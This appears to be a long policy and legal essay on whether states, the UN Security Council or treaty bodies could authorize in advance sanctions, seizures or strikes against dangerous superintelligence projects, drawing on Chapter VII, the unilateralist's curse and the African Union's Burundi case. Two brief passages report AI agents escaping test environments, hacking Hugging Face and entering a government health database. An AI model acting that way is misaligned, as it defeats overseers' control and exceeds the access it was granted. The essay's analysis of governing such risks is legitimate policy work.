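# Advance Authorization of Decisive Action Against Dangerous AI Development

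## What authorizing action in advance means

Advance authorization is permission for coercive action, given on stated conditions by a recognized body or a treaty before the case arises. Lawyers have long argued over such permissions in cases involving wars, massacres and nuclear weapons. The idea is newer in AI policy, where the action would stop a project that other states consider dangerous to everyone.

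Suppose most governments have agreed that nobody may train artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. One country's intelligence service reports that another state is secretly doing so. Its evidence is a missing shipment of AI chips, a new power line to a site in the mountains, and an engineer who has left the country and is willing to talk. The suspected government says the site is used for weather forecasting and turns inspectors away. If the report is right, the training run may be only weeks from finishing. The other governments have to judge whether the report is right and decide whether they are allowed to act, which of them can do so, and how far they can go.

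With an advance authorization, they would already have settled most of that. They would have agreed on a trigger (the condition that, once shown to hold, permits or requires action), on who decides whether it holds, and on what steps they could take.

### The ladder of action

Decisive action covers every coercive step meant to stop an AI project, and most of these steps involve no explosives. The mildest is a demand for inspection with a penalty for refusing. Economic measures come next. Other states stop selling chips and chipmaking machines, freeze assets, or bar the project's staff and suppliers from their markets. Cyber disruption goes further by interfering with the training run or its power and cooling. Seizure, the next step, means taking physical control of the chips, a ship carrying them, or the site. The last step is a military strike that destroys the hardware.

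States might escalate through steps like these without authorization. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes rival powers that begin with espionage, move to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or nearby power plants, and in dire circumstances turn to wider hostilities. Its model for the covert stage is Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The paper presents this mutual interference as what states will do by default. Authorization is poorly suited to the covert steps, because a council of many governments can hardly debate a secret operation without revealing it. An authorized sequence would more naturally start in the open, with the demand for inspection.

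### What the law allows

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, member states must refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another. In the International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), a committee of lawyers from many countries took "force" to mean armed or physical force. The Charter's drafters did not accept proposals to include economic pressure. A chip embargo is therefore not "force", though it may break other rules, such as the one against intervening in another state's affairs. A missile strike plainly is "force". Cyber operations are harder to classify, and the committee expected some of them to strain the definition.

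The committee rejected the argument that Article 2(4) bans force only when it is aimed at a state's "territorial integrity or political independence". On the committee's reading, a government could not defend a strike on a single data centre by saying it had no such aim. The drafters added those words to reassure weaker states, and explained at the time that they wanted a prohibition with no loopholes. The committee was less sure about very small uses of force, such as a bombing by a handful of agents, and found no conclusive evidence either that the ban has a lower limit or that it has none.

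States broadly accept three grounds on which one of them may use force on another's territory.

The best known is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of a state, and of those helping it, to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Training even an alarming model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first to stop an imminent attack, but far fewer would extend this to a danger that a computer program might pose months later. The legality of bombing the site in the mountains would depend largely on this gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is meant to close this gap by treating ASI development anywhere as a threat to all parties.

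The second ground is authorization by the Security Council. The Council has fifteen members, and under Chapter VII of the Charter it can impose sanctions or authorize force once it has found a threat to the peace. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision. China and the United States, the two countries with the strongest AI industries, therefore each have a veto.

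The third is the consent of the state where the action takes place. The International Law Association's committee did not count this as a true exception to the ban, because a government that duly invites foreign forces in is not a target of force in the sense of Article 2(4). Consent would work well against a company or a criminal group that had hidden a project from its own government. In the mountain case the government is the suspect and will not agree, though it might have agreed years earlier, when it had nothing to hide. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), by the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, proposes such an arrangement to deal with coups and massacres. A state authorizes intervention on its own territory in advance, names the states that may intervene, and sets the conditions.

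There are few other legal grounds for using force. Force as punishment or reprisal is illegal, and force to avert a humanitarian catastrophe remains controversial. A group of like-minded states also cannot authorize force by its own vote, because Article 53 requires regional organizations to get the Council's authorization before taking enforcement action.

### Permission beforehand or justification afterwards

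States that use force without permission generally explain themselves later. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites without a mandate from the Security Council, and afterwards justified the attack as self-defence. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. The strike is a precedent for using force, but a weak one for a treaty regime, because one government chose the target, the timing and the legal argument.

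An attack on an AI project is also hard to justify after the event because destroying a data centre destroys much of the evidence of what was running there. Apart from the damage and any retaliation, the result would look much the same from outside whether the attack had prevented a catastrophe or there had been no danger. The dispute over whether it was necessary might never end, which is a good reason to argue about the evidence before acting.

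Shared judgement is another reason. A government that must convince others has to show them what it knows, and they can correct its mistakes, for example by pointing out that a suspicious power line feeds an aluminium smelter. The prospect of an agreed response may also deter violations. Yudkowsky and Soares want signatories to make every effort to announce that they would use force, so that no government miscalculates and makes force necessary. But Article 2(4) prohibits threats as well as the use of force, so a state that threatens an unlawful strike already violates it. A threat to use lawfully authorized force avoids this problem, and a potential violator has more reason to believe it.

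Speed matters too, because governments that begin to negotiate only when the intelligence arrives may still be negotiating when the training run finishes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, makes a broader version of the point. It calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand, and argues that even people who see no need for a halt today should want the world to be able to call one.

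The last argument for authorizing action in advance is that it encourages restraint. Governments write loose mandates when they are frightened. Before a crisis, they do not know who the suspect will be, and it could be them, so they have reason to insist on proof, a proportionate response and an end date. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) reasons similarly, defending preventive force only within a system of rules that holds states accountable both before and after they act.

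One serious objection is that a standing licence could be abused. A state with a lead in AI could invoke it against a competitor that was catching up and claim legal authority for doing so. Without the licence, that state would have to break the law openly, which some governments would hesitate to do.

The other objection is that nobody can describe the case in advance. Barnett and Scher note that outsiders can observe and disrupt AI projects today largely because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change. A mandate written around giant data centres would be of little use against a project that didn't need one. Wording broad enough to cover whatever comes next would give up much of the restraint that early rules were meant to provide. This second objection seems harder to meet through careful drafting, because an abuse can at least be challenged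 in court or by a vote, while a gap in the text goes unnoticed until a case arises that it doesn't cover.

### Two ways to be wrong

Every design for authorization has to trade off two errors. States may act wrongly, by bombing a weather centre or starting a war over a project that was no threat, or they may fail to act while a real danger grows. The usual example of wrongful action is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons that turned out not to exist, and the usual example of failure to act is the Rwandan genocide of 1994. A rule that makes action harder somewhat reduces the risk of wrongful action but increases the risk of inaction, and a looser rule does the reverse. Better evidence reduces both errors, while changing the number of votes required mostly trades one for the other.

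The danger of wrongful action grows when several states could each act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the hypothetical example of twenty technologically advanced nations, any of which could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would be a mistake, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everybody. Each government makes an honest estimate, without selfishness or systematic bias but with some error, and a single favourable estimate is enough for the action to happen. When the action is a bad idea, the government that most overestimates its benefits decides for all of them, and each additional government able to act makes a serious mistake more likely. The paper named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

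The mountain site fits the pattern. Ten governments may look at similar pictures, and nine may conclude that the place probably does forecast the weather. If the tenth disagrees and has long-range missiles and nothing to restrain it, it can attack anyway. The curse also applies to building superintelligence, because among the states and firms able to try, the one most wrongly confident of its safety goes first. The curse is therefore a reason to stop reckless developers, but also a reason not to let any single state decide alone to stop them.

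The unilateralist's curse can also occur in reverse. When any member of a group can block an initiative, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, the most pessimistic member decides, and good initiatives fail too often. Giving every state a veto over action would keep the most optimistic state from acting alone, but it would create this opposite problem.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The parties can pool their evidence. Each can discount its own view by considering what it would imply if it alone favoured acting. Or all can keep their private opinions but leave the decision to an institution, such as an authorizing body, which they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". Their model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but governments judging a rival's AI project also have other concerns. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly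 Good*, an online essay in reply, defends people who acted without society's consent and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support their principle.

### Why AI, and who disagrees

The case for preparing such measures depends on how large one believes the danger to be. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, note that in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That statement did not commit its signatories to the use of force. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, hold that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that this could justify limited military action or even war.

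Some officials and strategists support similar measures for a different reason: they fear that a rival will develop advanced AI first and dominate. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), on how human-level AI could shape the contest between the United States and China. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes wants the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres and to consider carrying them out. Both fears could lead to a strike on the same data centre, but they are not equally good grounds for authorizing one. China and the United States could both sign a treaty about a danger to everyone, but not one based on the fear of losing a race, because the state that expects to win has no reason to sign.

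Many people reject the premise, or at least the urgency. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. This disagreement affects enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares expect few violators because they think no leader who understood the threat would want to build dangerous AI. They admit that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. Whether decisive action would be a rare last resort or a recurring event depends on which of these beliefs governments come to hold.

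Others take the danger seriously but fear the remedy more. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI, alongside loss of control over AI itself. It defines catastrophic events as those that could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. It favors cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. Barnett and Scher, despite their alarm about extinction, rate the risk of war as high if states hold AI back by threatening to sabotage one another, and as low if they build an off switch together. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that who authorizes an action may matter as much for peace as the action itself.

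As of December 2026, no international body has a standing power to stop an AI project. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He proposed a modest starting point of safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to an AFP account published in The Express Tribune as *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council to use two existing UN bodies, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. One is a Global Dialogue in which every country has a voice, and the other is a scientific panel that gives them all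 the same evidence. Neither can order an AI project to stop. If the report about the mountain site arrived tomorrow, governments seeking permission to use force would have to ask the Security Council for a fresh vote.

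## Using the Security Council's Chapter VII powers

A Security Council vote on the mountain site would start from Article 39 of the Charter, under which the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Until it makes such a finding, the Council can investigate and recommend, but it cannot compel a government to do anything.

### From a finding to the use of force

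Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, which freeze a situation without deciding who is right. In July 2006 the Council used this article to demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and gave it a month to comply. Iran maintained that it was enriching for civilian power, and the Council did not have to prove otherwise first. The Council could similarly demand that a government halt a training run while inspectors examine it.

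Iran carried on, and that December the Council imposed sanctions under Article 41 of the United Nations Charter, the part of Chapter VII that covers measures short of armed force. The article's examples include "complete or partial interruption of economic relations", but the list is open-ended. A ban on selling a suspect state chips, chipmaking machines or cloud computing would fit easily. The Council might also order states to cut a project's internet connections. Article 41 mentions "other means of communication", which some lawyers read as covering digital networks, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work.

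Article 42 lets the Council authorize force if it considers that sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council can therefore skip sanctions when they would work too slowly, as they surely would against a training run with three weeks left. The article refers to air, sea and land forces, and Security Council Report notes disagreement over whether it also covers cyber operations. A narrow reading would oddly let the Council authorize states to bomb a data centre but not to disable it remotely.

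Each of these decisions needs nine votes out of fifteen and fails if any permanent member votes against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Even if all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four of the ten elected members. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is trying to settle that dispute peacefully. This rule does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member accused of running a dangerous AI project could vote in its own case.

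### Who would carry out the action

The Charter's drafters meant the Council to have military forces available. Under Article 43, member states were to sign agreements promising it troops, bases and rights of passage. The military chiefs of the five permanent members, or their representatives, began to work out the details in 1946 but soon disagreed. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute equal forces, while the others wanted contributions comparable overall but different in kind. The five also disagreed about where the troops should be based and how soon they should go home after an operation. By the summer of 1948 the talks had failed, and no state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

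The Council came to rely on volunteer states instead. In 1950 it recommended that members help South Korea repel the North's invasion, and asked the United States to name the commander. The Soviet Union cast no veto because its delegate was boycotting the Council. In 1966 the Council called on Britain to stop, by force if necessary, tankers bringing oil for the breakaway government of Rhodesia. Resolution 678, on Iraq's 1990 occupation of Kuwait, established the modern form of this model, in which the Council sets out what may be done and willing states supply the forces and run the operation. The Charter doesn't describe this arrangement, but governments now broadly accept it.

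The Council could therefore permit a strike on an AI project or its seizure, but could not order any particular state to carry it out. Few states could destroy a hardened site or break into a well-defended computer network. Some of them are also competing to build the most advanced AI, so the Council might have to entrust the operation to the suspect's main rival.

### What has counted as a threat to the peace

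The Charter does not define "threat to the peace", and Security Council Report calls the Council's findings "fundamentally political rather than strictly legal", so members have wide discretion. In 1995 the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a finding must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. But no court regularly reviews the Council's decisions, so in practice the limit is that a finding needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

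In Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace. It ordered every state, rather than a named country, to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. These obligations had no end date. Lawyers often describe the resolution as the Council's first piece of general legislation.

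Resolution 1540 (2004) applied the method to a technology. The Council affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to the peace, and required all states to pass laws to keep such weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. States also had to guard and account for the materials used to make these weapons. The resolution did not authorize force, and its supporters said so during the debate to reassure governments that feared it might.

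In Resolution 2177 (2014), the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security, applying the term to a disease rather than a human enemy. But the resolution did not invoke Chapter VII by name, and it mostly urged states to send help and lift travel restrictions.

The expansion has not been steady. In 2020 the Council described the COVID-19 pandemic only as "likely to endanger" international peace, the Charter's phrase for disputes that call for peaceful settlement. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution, supported by twelve members, that would have made the security effects of climate change a regular part of the Council's work. Even a global, well-documented danger can fail to qualify as a threat to the peace if one permanent member thinks it should be handled elsewhere.

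### Whether AI development could qualify

The text of the United Nations Charter does not exclude AI from the Security Council's Chapter VII powers. Security Council Report describes the Charter's rules on peace and security as technology-neutral because they deal with effects rather than means. Article 2(7) protects domestic jurisdiction but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a government could not object to such measures on the grounds that a data centre on its own soil is a domestic matter.

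Resolution 1540 seems the closest precedent. The Council adopted it in 2004 because terrorists might acquire a nuclear weapon, although none had ever set one off. The Council's response to Ebola is a weaker parallel. It shows that a threat needs no hostile intent, which matters if the fear is that an AI system escapes its makers' control. But Ebola had killed more than 2,000 people by the time the Council acted, and nobody disputed that it was dangerous, whereas governments still dispute whether a large training run is.

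In September 2026, France argued that the Council has competence over AI because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council already deals with threats of this kind. But the argument concerns misuse, so it would support controls on who may use a powerful model more readily than a ban on training one.

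The Council can act before an attack because a threat to the peace concerns harm that has not yet happened. A state relying on self-defence, by contrast, must generally wait for an attack. The Charter refers to "preventive or enforcement action" by the United Nations. In 2004 a panel of senior officials appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan concluded that the Council could authorize force preventively, and that states with good evidence for such action should bring that evidence to the Council. The Council cannot, however, use Chapter VII if it finds that nothing threatens the peace.

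An advance authorization would therefore have to identify something that exists today as the threat, for instance the growing ability of states and companies to build ASI without agreed controls. It could then permit specified steps against anyone who later met the trigger. The Council has done something like this on a small scale. In 2008 it allowed states to pursue pirates into Somali waters, and in 2015 to board and seize smugglers' boats off Libya, in both cases without knowing who the offenders would be. A resolution that let navies seize smuggled chips at sea would not be very different. But the Somali permission lasted six months and the Libyan one a year, and each applied to one stretch of water and targeted criminals. Somalia's government had also consented. Permission to bomb the territory of a government not yet identified would go much further and appears to have no precedent.

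Advance authorization would also require settling who decides that the trigger has been met. If each state may decide for itself, the unilateralist's curse returns. If the Council decides, every permanent member gets a second chance to use its veto, which defeats much of the purpose of authorizing action in advance.

### What the Council has done on AI

So far the Council has mostly talked about AI. At its first meeting on the subject, in July 2023, China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it for censorship, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In October 2024 all fifteen members agreed on a statement about scientific developments and peace. Early drafts had tied the subject to early warning and conflict prevention, but one member had that passage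 removed, according to a study by Security Council Report. In the same study, Security Council Report counts 23 Council meetings devoted to technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal.

At an open debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). That December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement that promised to keep following AI's implications for the Council's mandate but took no position on governance. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, attributes the careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

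The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 came closest to addressing dangerous AI development. New York University's Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. That July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

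The permanent members' replies differed widely. France wanted common rules under the UN, and Britain wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe and its makers transparent. Kratsios said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's delegate wanted each state to set its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report of the meeting. Some governments outside the permanent five also have doubts, partly about fairness. In a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt cautioned that the Council should not legislate for states that have no seat on it.

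An informal expert group on technology, which Security Council Report had recommended in March, first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Six days later, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change. Guterres, who had called for a global framework on AI risks the day before, told the Council that it had a "special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilizing peace, and that the countries with the most capable AI carried the greatest responsibility. Xinhua reported that he also wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying risks. Such baselines would give the Council a standard it currently lacks for applying Article 39, though they would not themselves authorize action.

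China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main forum for governing technology, wanted AI kept under human control, and opposed using a technological lead to violate other states' sovereignty. According to Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), Fu also argued that the more urgent a situation looked, the more restraint governments should show, so that diplomacy had time to work. That argument is hard to reconcile with a mandate designed for quick action.

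None of these meetings produced a finding that AI threatens the peace. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, describes the implications of AI for such findings under Article 39 as "underdeveloped". It concludes that the permanent members are too divided to create a dedicated body or agenda item, and recommends adapting the Council's existing tools. The paper is mainly about AI used in conflicts, such as automated targeting and cyberattacks. A training run that has not yet harmed anyone is even less like the cases the Council knows how to handle.

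### Against whom the route could work

Because the United States and China have vetoes, the Council cannot act against the leading AI developers unless their governments agree. On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. If Australia had asked the Council to halt OpenAI's training runs, the United States could have vetoed the request. Russia used its veto this way in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. There are proposals to reform the veto, but all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter.

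The protection extends beyond the five permanent members, since they also shield allies and may come to shield good customers. The Chapter VII route remains open against a project that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to defend, such as one run by a company or criminal group in a weak state, or by an isolated government whose program alarms both. Terrorists' use of AI is probably the easiest case. The September instalment of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that militants' use of AI was already on the agenda of the Council's counter-terrorism meeting on 11 September 2026. The mountain site could also qualify if the state that owns it has no powerful allies.

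The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the two governments on AI incidents, which is some sign that they can agree on limited measures. A natural next step would be a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 that obliges every state to keep private groups from building ASI, since neither country would have to give up its own program. Other governments could fairly complain that the two leading countries were closing the field to others after entering it themselves, and could cite China's own demand for non-discriminatory access to technology.

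### Binding states that signed nothing

Even so, the Council can bind states that have not agreed to a particular measure, which no group of like-minded governments can do. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a government that wanted to build ASI could stay out of MIRI's draft treaty. But all 193 UN members have already agreed, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 that duty overrides their other treaties. If the Council ordered a chip embargo, a state could not cite a free trade agreement with the suspected country as grounds for refusing to take part.

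The Security Council can quickly make treaty rules binding on all states. With Resolution 1373, it took one vote to impose several rules from a 1999 convention against financing terrorism that too few states had ratified for it to take effect. The Council could do the same with the central prohibition of an AI treaty, binding even the states that had declined to sign.

States can still disobey the Council when they are legally bound to comply. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After its first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Council unanimously ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and imposed sanctions under Article 41. North Korea has since conducted five more nuclear tests.

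## Consenting by treaty to later intervention

Buchanan and Keohane proposed in 2011 that governments consent by treaty, in advance, to later intervention. By then, every African country except Morocco had already joined such a treaty. Intervention under such a treaty may not need a Security Council vote, but the treaty covers only governments that chose to sign it.

### The African Union's clause

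Article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act (2000), the founding treaty of the African Union (AU), establishes "the right of the Union to intervene in a ..." in grave circumstances, namely war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly, made up of the members' heads of state or government, decides whether to intervene. It acts by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Ben Kioko, then the AU's legal adviser, points out in *The right of intervention under the African Union's Constitutive Act* (2003) that the Assembly does not need the consent of the state concerned. A state can ask for help under a separate clause, Article 4(j).

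The AU's predecessor, the Organization of African Unity (OAU), had forbidden interference in members' internal affairs. Kioko writes that some conflicts never came before the OAU's conflict-prevention body because the government concerned said everything was under control. In 1986 Yoweri Museveni, the new president of Uganda, told the other heads of state that Ugandans felt betrayed by Africa's silence while their rulers killed three quarters of a million people. The OAU's failure to act during the Rwandan genocide finally changed the leaders' minds. According to Kioko, they wanted the AU to have the power to intervene if anything similar threatened.

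International law defines all three crimes, and the Assembly cannot easily broaden definitions it did not write. In 2003 the AU adopted an amendment that would also allow intervention, on the recommendation of its fifteen-member Peace and Security Council, against a serious threat to "legitimate order", a much looser ground. The amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, and the legal scholar Svicevic describes it as not yet in force. Libya had started the discussion by proposing intervention in cases of unrest or external aggression, and many delegations thought the existing threshold too high. The researchers Kathryn Sturman and Evarist Baimu objected that the new ground would protect states rather than people. A president facing mass protests could presumably call the protesters a threat to legitimate order. Kioko replied that rescuing an abusive regime would contradict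 the AU's declared values, but conceded that no text specifies which situations the amendment covers. A treaty that allowed intervention against "destabilizing" AI projects would have the same weakness.

### Burundi, 2015 to 2016

President Pierre Nkurunziza's decision to seek a third term in 2015 set off protests, a failed coup and months of killing. By December at least 400 people had died and 220,000 had fled to neighbouring states, according to UNHCR's *UN Security Council calls for stepped up mediation efforts in conflict-torn Burundi*. *Are African heads of state dropping the ball in Burundi?*, from the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), reports that African human rights investigators had noted targeted assassinations and torture.

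On 17 December the AU's Peace and Security Council, meeting at the level of ambassadors, authorized an African Prevention and Protection Mission in Burundi. The African Union's communiqué gave it an initial term of six months. Williams (2016), in *The AU’s Less Coercive Diplomacy on Burundi*, reports that the force was to have 5,000 members and that Burundi had 96 hours to accept it. If Burundi refused, the Council would recommend that the Assembly intervene under Article 4(h). Dersso (2024), in *AU Decision Making on Burundi*, calls this invocation of the article "precedent-setting". ISS's *Highlights of PSC decisions in December 2015* says the Council took its decision under Article 4(h), but strictly it could not have done so, because the article reserves that decision for the Assembly. The Council had approved a force that depended on Burundi's consent and threatened to recommend intervention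 if Burundi withheld it.

Burundi refused, and Nkurunziza said Burundians would fight the troops if they came. The UN Security Council took note of the plan and called for dialogue.

The Peace and Security Council met again on 29 January 2016, this time with heads of state instead of ambassadors. The Gambia openly opposed sending troops without Burundi's consent, according to ISS. In the meeting's communiqué, the Council called deployment "premature", noted that Burundi had committed itself to talks, and decided against sending the force. The Assembly, which met over the next two days, did not overrule the Council. It chose to send a delegation to negotiate with Nkurunziza, as Foltyn reported for Deutsche Welle. Ibrahima Fall, a senior AU diplomat, called sending troops without Burundi's approval "unimaginable", according to *African Union buckles as Burundi force blocked by government refusal*,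 although the Constitutive Act had provided for it.

### Failure or deterrence

In August 2022 the jurist Dire Tladi wrote that the AU had "yet to" act on Article 4(h) (Tladi 2022). There is little evidence that the clause, though unused, has made governments behave better. Mass killing began in Darfur in 2003, about two years after the Constitutive Act took effect, even though Sudan was a party to it. In 2017 a UN commission of inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that crimes against humanity had occurred in Burundi since April 2015, which would have met the clause's trigger.

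The ultimatum may still have had some deterrent effect. Burundi's government joined talks in Uganda eleven days later, and Williams, who had described the AU's approach as coercive diplomacy, thinks the outcome was more complicated than simple failure. But the talks produced no settlement, and after January Nkurunziza had little reason to take a second threat seriously.

Amvane (2015), in *Intervention pursuant to article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act*, attributes the AU's reluctance to its being a "heads of state club", like the OAU before it. Many of its members won doubtful elections themselves, and none wants to set a precedent that the others could use against him. ReliefWeb's *In hindsight* similarly concludes from Burundi that the leaders are not ready to intervene in a member state without its consent. Dyani-Mhango, in *Reflections on the African Union’s Right to Intervene*, reads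 the article as a legal duty to intervene, but the text grants only a right, and the heads of state have treated its use as optional.

Money and risk also matter. Kioko put the average cost of one peacekeeper at $130 a day, excluding weapons, equipment and vehicles. At that rate, 5,000 peacekeepers would cost nearly $120 million over six months, and this force might have had to fight its way in. Intervention on request is much easier. In 2008 the president of the Comoros asked for help regaining control of the island of Anjouan, and the AU successfully intervened with troops under Article 4(j).

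Governments enforcing an AI treaty would face some of the same obstacles. Most have no frontier AI project, so they have less reason than an African president to fear that the precedent would be used against them. But many would be voting against a supplier or military protector, and a state able to build ASI would probably be far better armed than Burundi.

### Whether old consent binds a new government

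In *Intervention by Invitation*, Corten sets out the usual reasoning that consent given at the time of an operation takes it outside the ban on force. The case is harder when a state signed a treaty allowing intervention in 2000 but its government refuses in 2015.

Such treaties have a long and partly discreditable history. A 1903 treaty allowed the United States to intervene in Cuba to protect "life, property and liberty", and President Theodore Roosevelt relied on it to send troops in 1906. David Wippman's *Treaty-Based Intervention: Who Can Say No?* (1995) traces how states came to avoid these treaties by the mid-twentieth century, mainly because critics saw them as tools of colonial control.

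Hathaway, Brower and colleagues (2013), in *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention*, want to revive such treaties through regional organizations. They regard a treaty clause as consent given in advance. A government that binds itself this way, because it fears what may become of its country, is using its sovereignty rather than surrendering it.

One objection is that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. On this ground, the American lawyer Louis Henkin argued that even if Panama had signed a treaty permitting the 1989 US invasion, the treaty would have been void. Hathaway and colleagues answer that intervention by consent does not breach the ban, so a treaty giving that consent does not conflict with the norm. They also note that some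 scholars doubt whether the ban is peremptory.

Their answer works only if the earlier consent is still valid when the troops arrive. The Israeli lawyers Yoram Dinstein and Eliav Lieblich hold that a state can withdraw its consent at any time, whatever the treaty says. If they are right, a clause like Article 4(h) adds almost nothing to an ordinary invitation, because it cannot authorize intervention when the government objects.

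Hathaway and colleagues give several reasons to think they are wrong. The UN Charter is also a treaty that states chose to join, and no state can escape Chapter VII by renouncing the Charter just before an intervention. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops without formalities, partly because no treaty had established that consent. This implies that consent given by treaty would be harder to withdraw. Even a state that believes a treaty is void must normally notify the other parties and give them three months to object.

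The comparison with the Charter seems the weakest of these arguments, since the Charter makes Council action an exception to the ban on force and has no similar exception for other treaties. The Court's remark gives more support, but the judges did not have to decide what would happen if a treaty had existed. Much of the case therefore relies on inference.

Wippman looked instead at who speaks for the state. If the government in office represents the state as a whole, its decision may count as the state's will. A junta or one side in a civil war has a weaker claim to represent the state. The Organization of American States applied a similar idea in 2009. When the regime that had seized power in Honduras tried to leave the organization, an official replied that only legitimate governments can withdraw. This approach suits massacres and coups, which often involve a dispute over who governs.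 It is less useful for AI, because the government hiding a training run will usually be one everybody recognizes.

For such a government, the withdrawal clause matters most. The AU and the West African bloc ECOWAS both require a year's notice, and a departing member remains bound until the year is up. Hathaway and colleagues recommend this delay so that no state can leave just as the others prepare to act. A year's notice would keep a government bound through the last three weeks of a training run, but it offers little protection against a government that gives notice first and starts building when the notice expires.

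### Whether the Security Council must still approve

The AU is a regional organization, so Article 53 would seem to oblige it to ask the Security Council first. Kioko recounts that when the Constitutive Act's drafters were asked whether the AU could intervene without going through the Council, they dismissed the question "out of hand". African leaders were tired of waiting for a Council that had done little for Rwanda. In *La compatibilité de l’article 4(h) de l’Acte constitutif de l’Union africaine*, however, Mpunga Biayi and Badinga Citala conclude from the same history that the founders did not mean to challenge the UN system.

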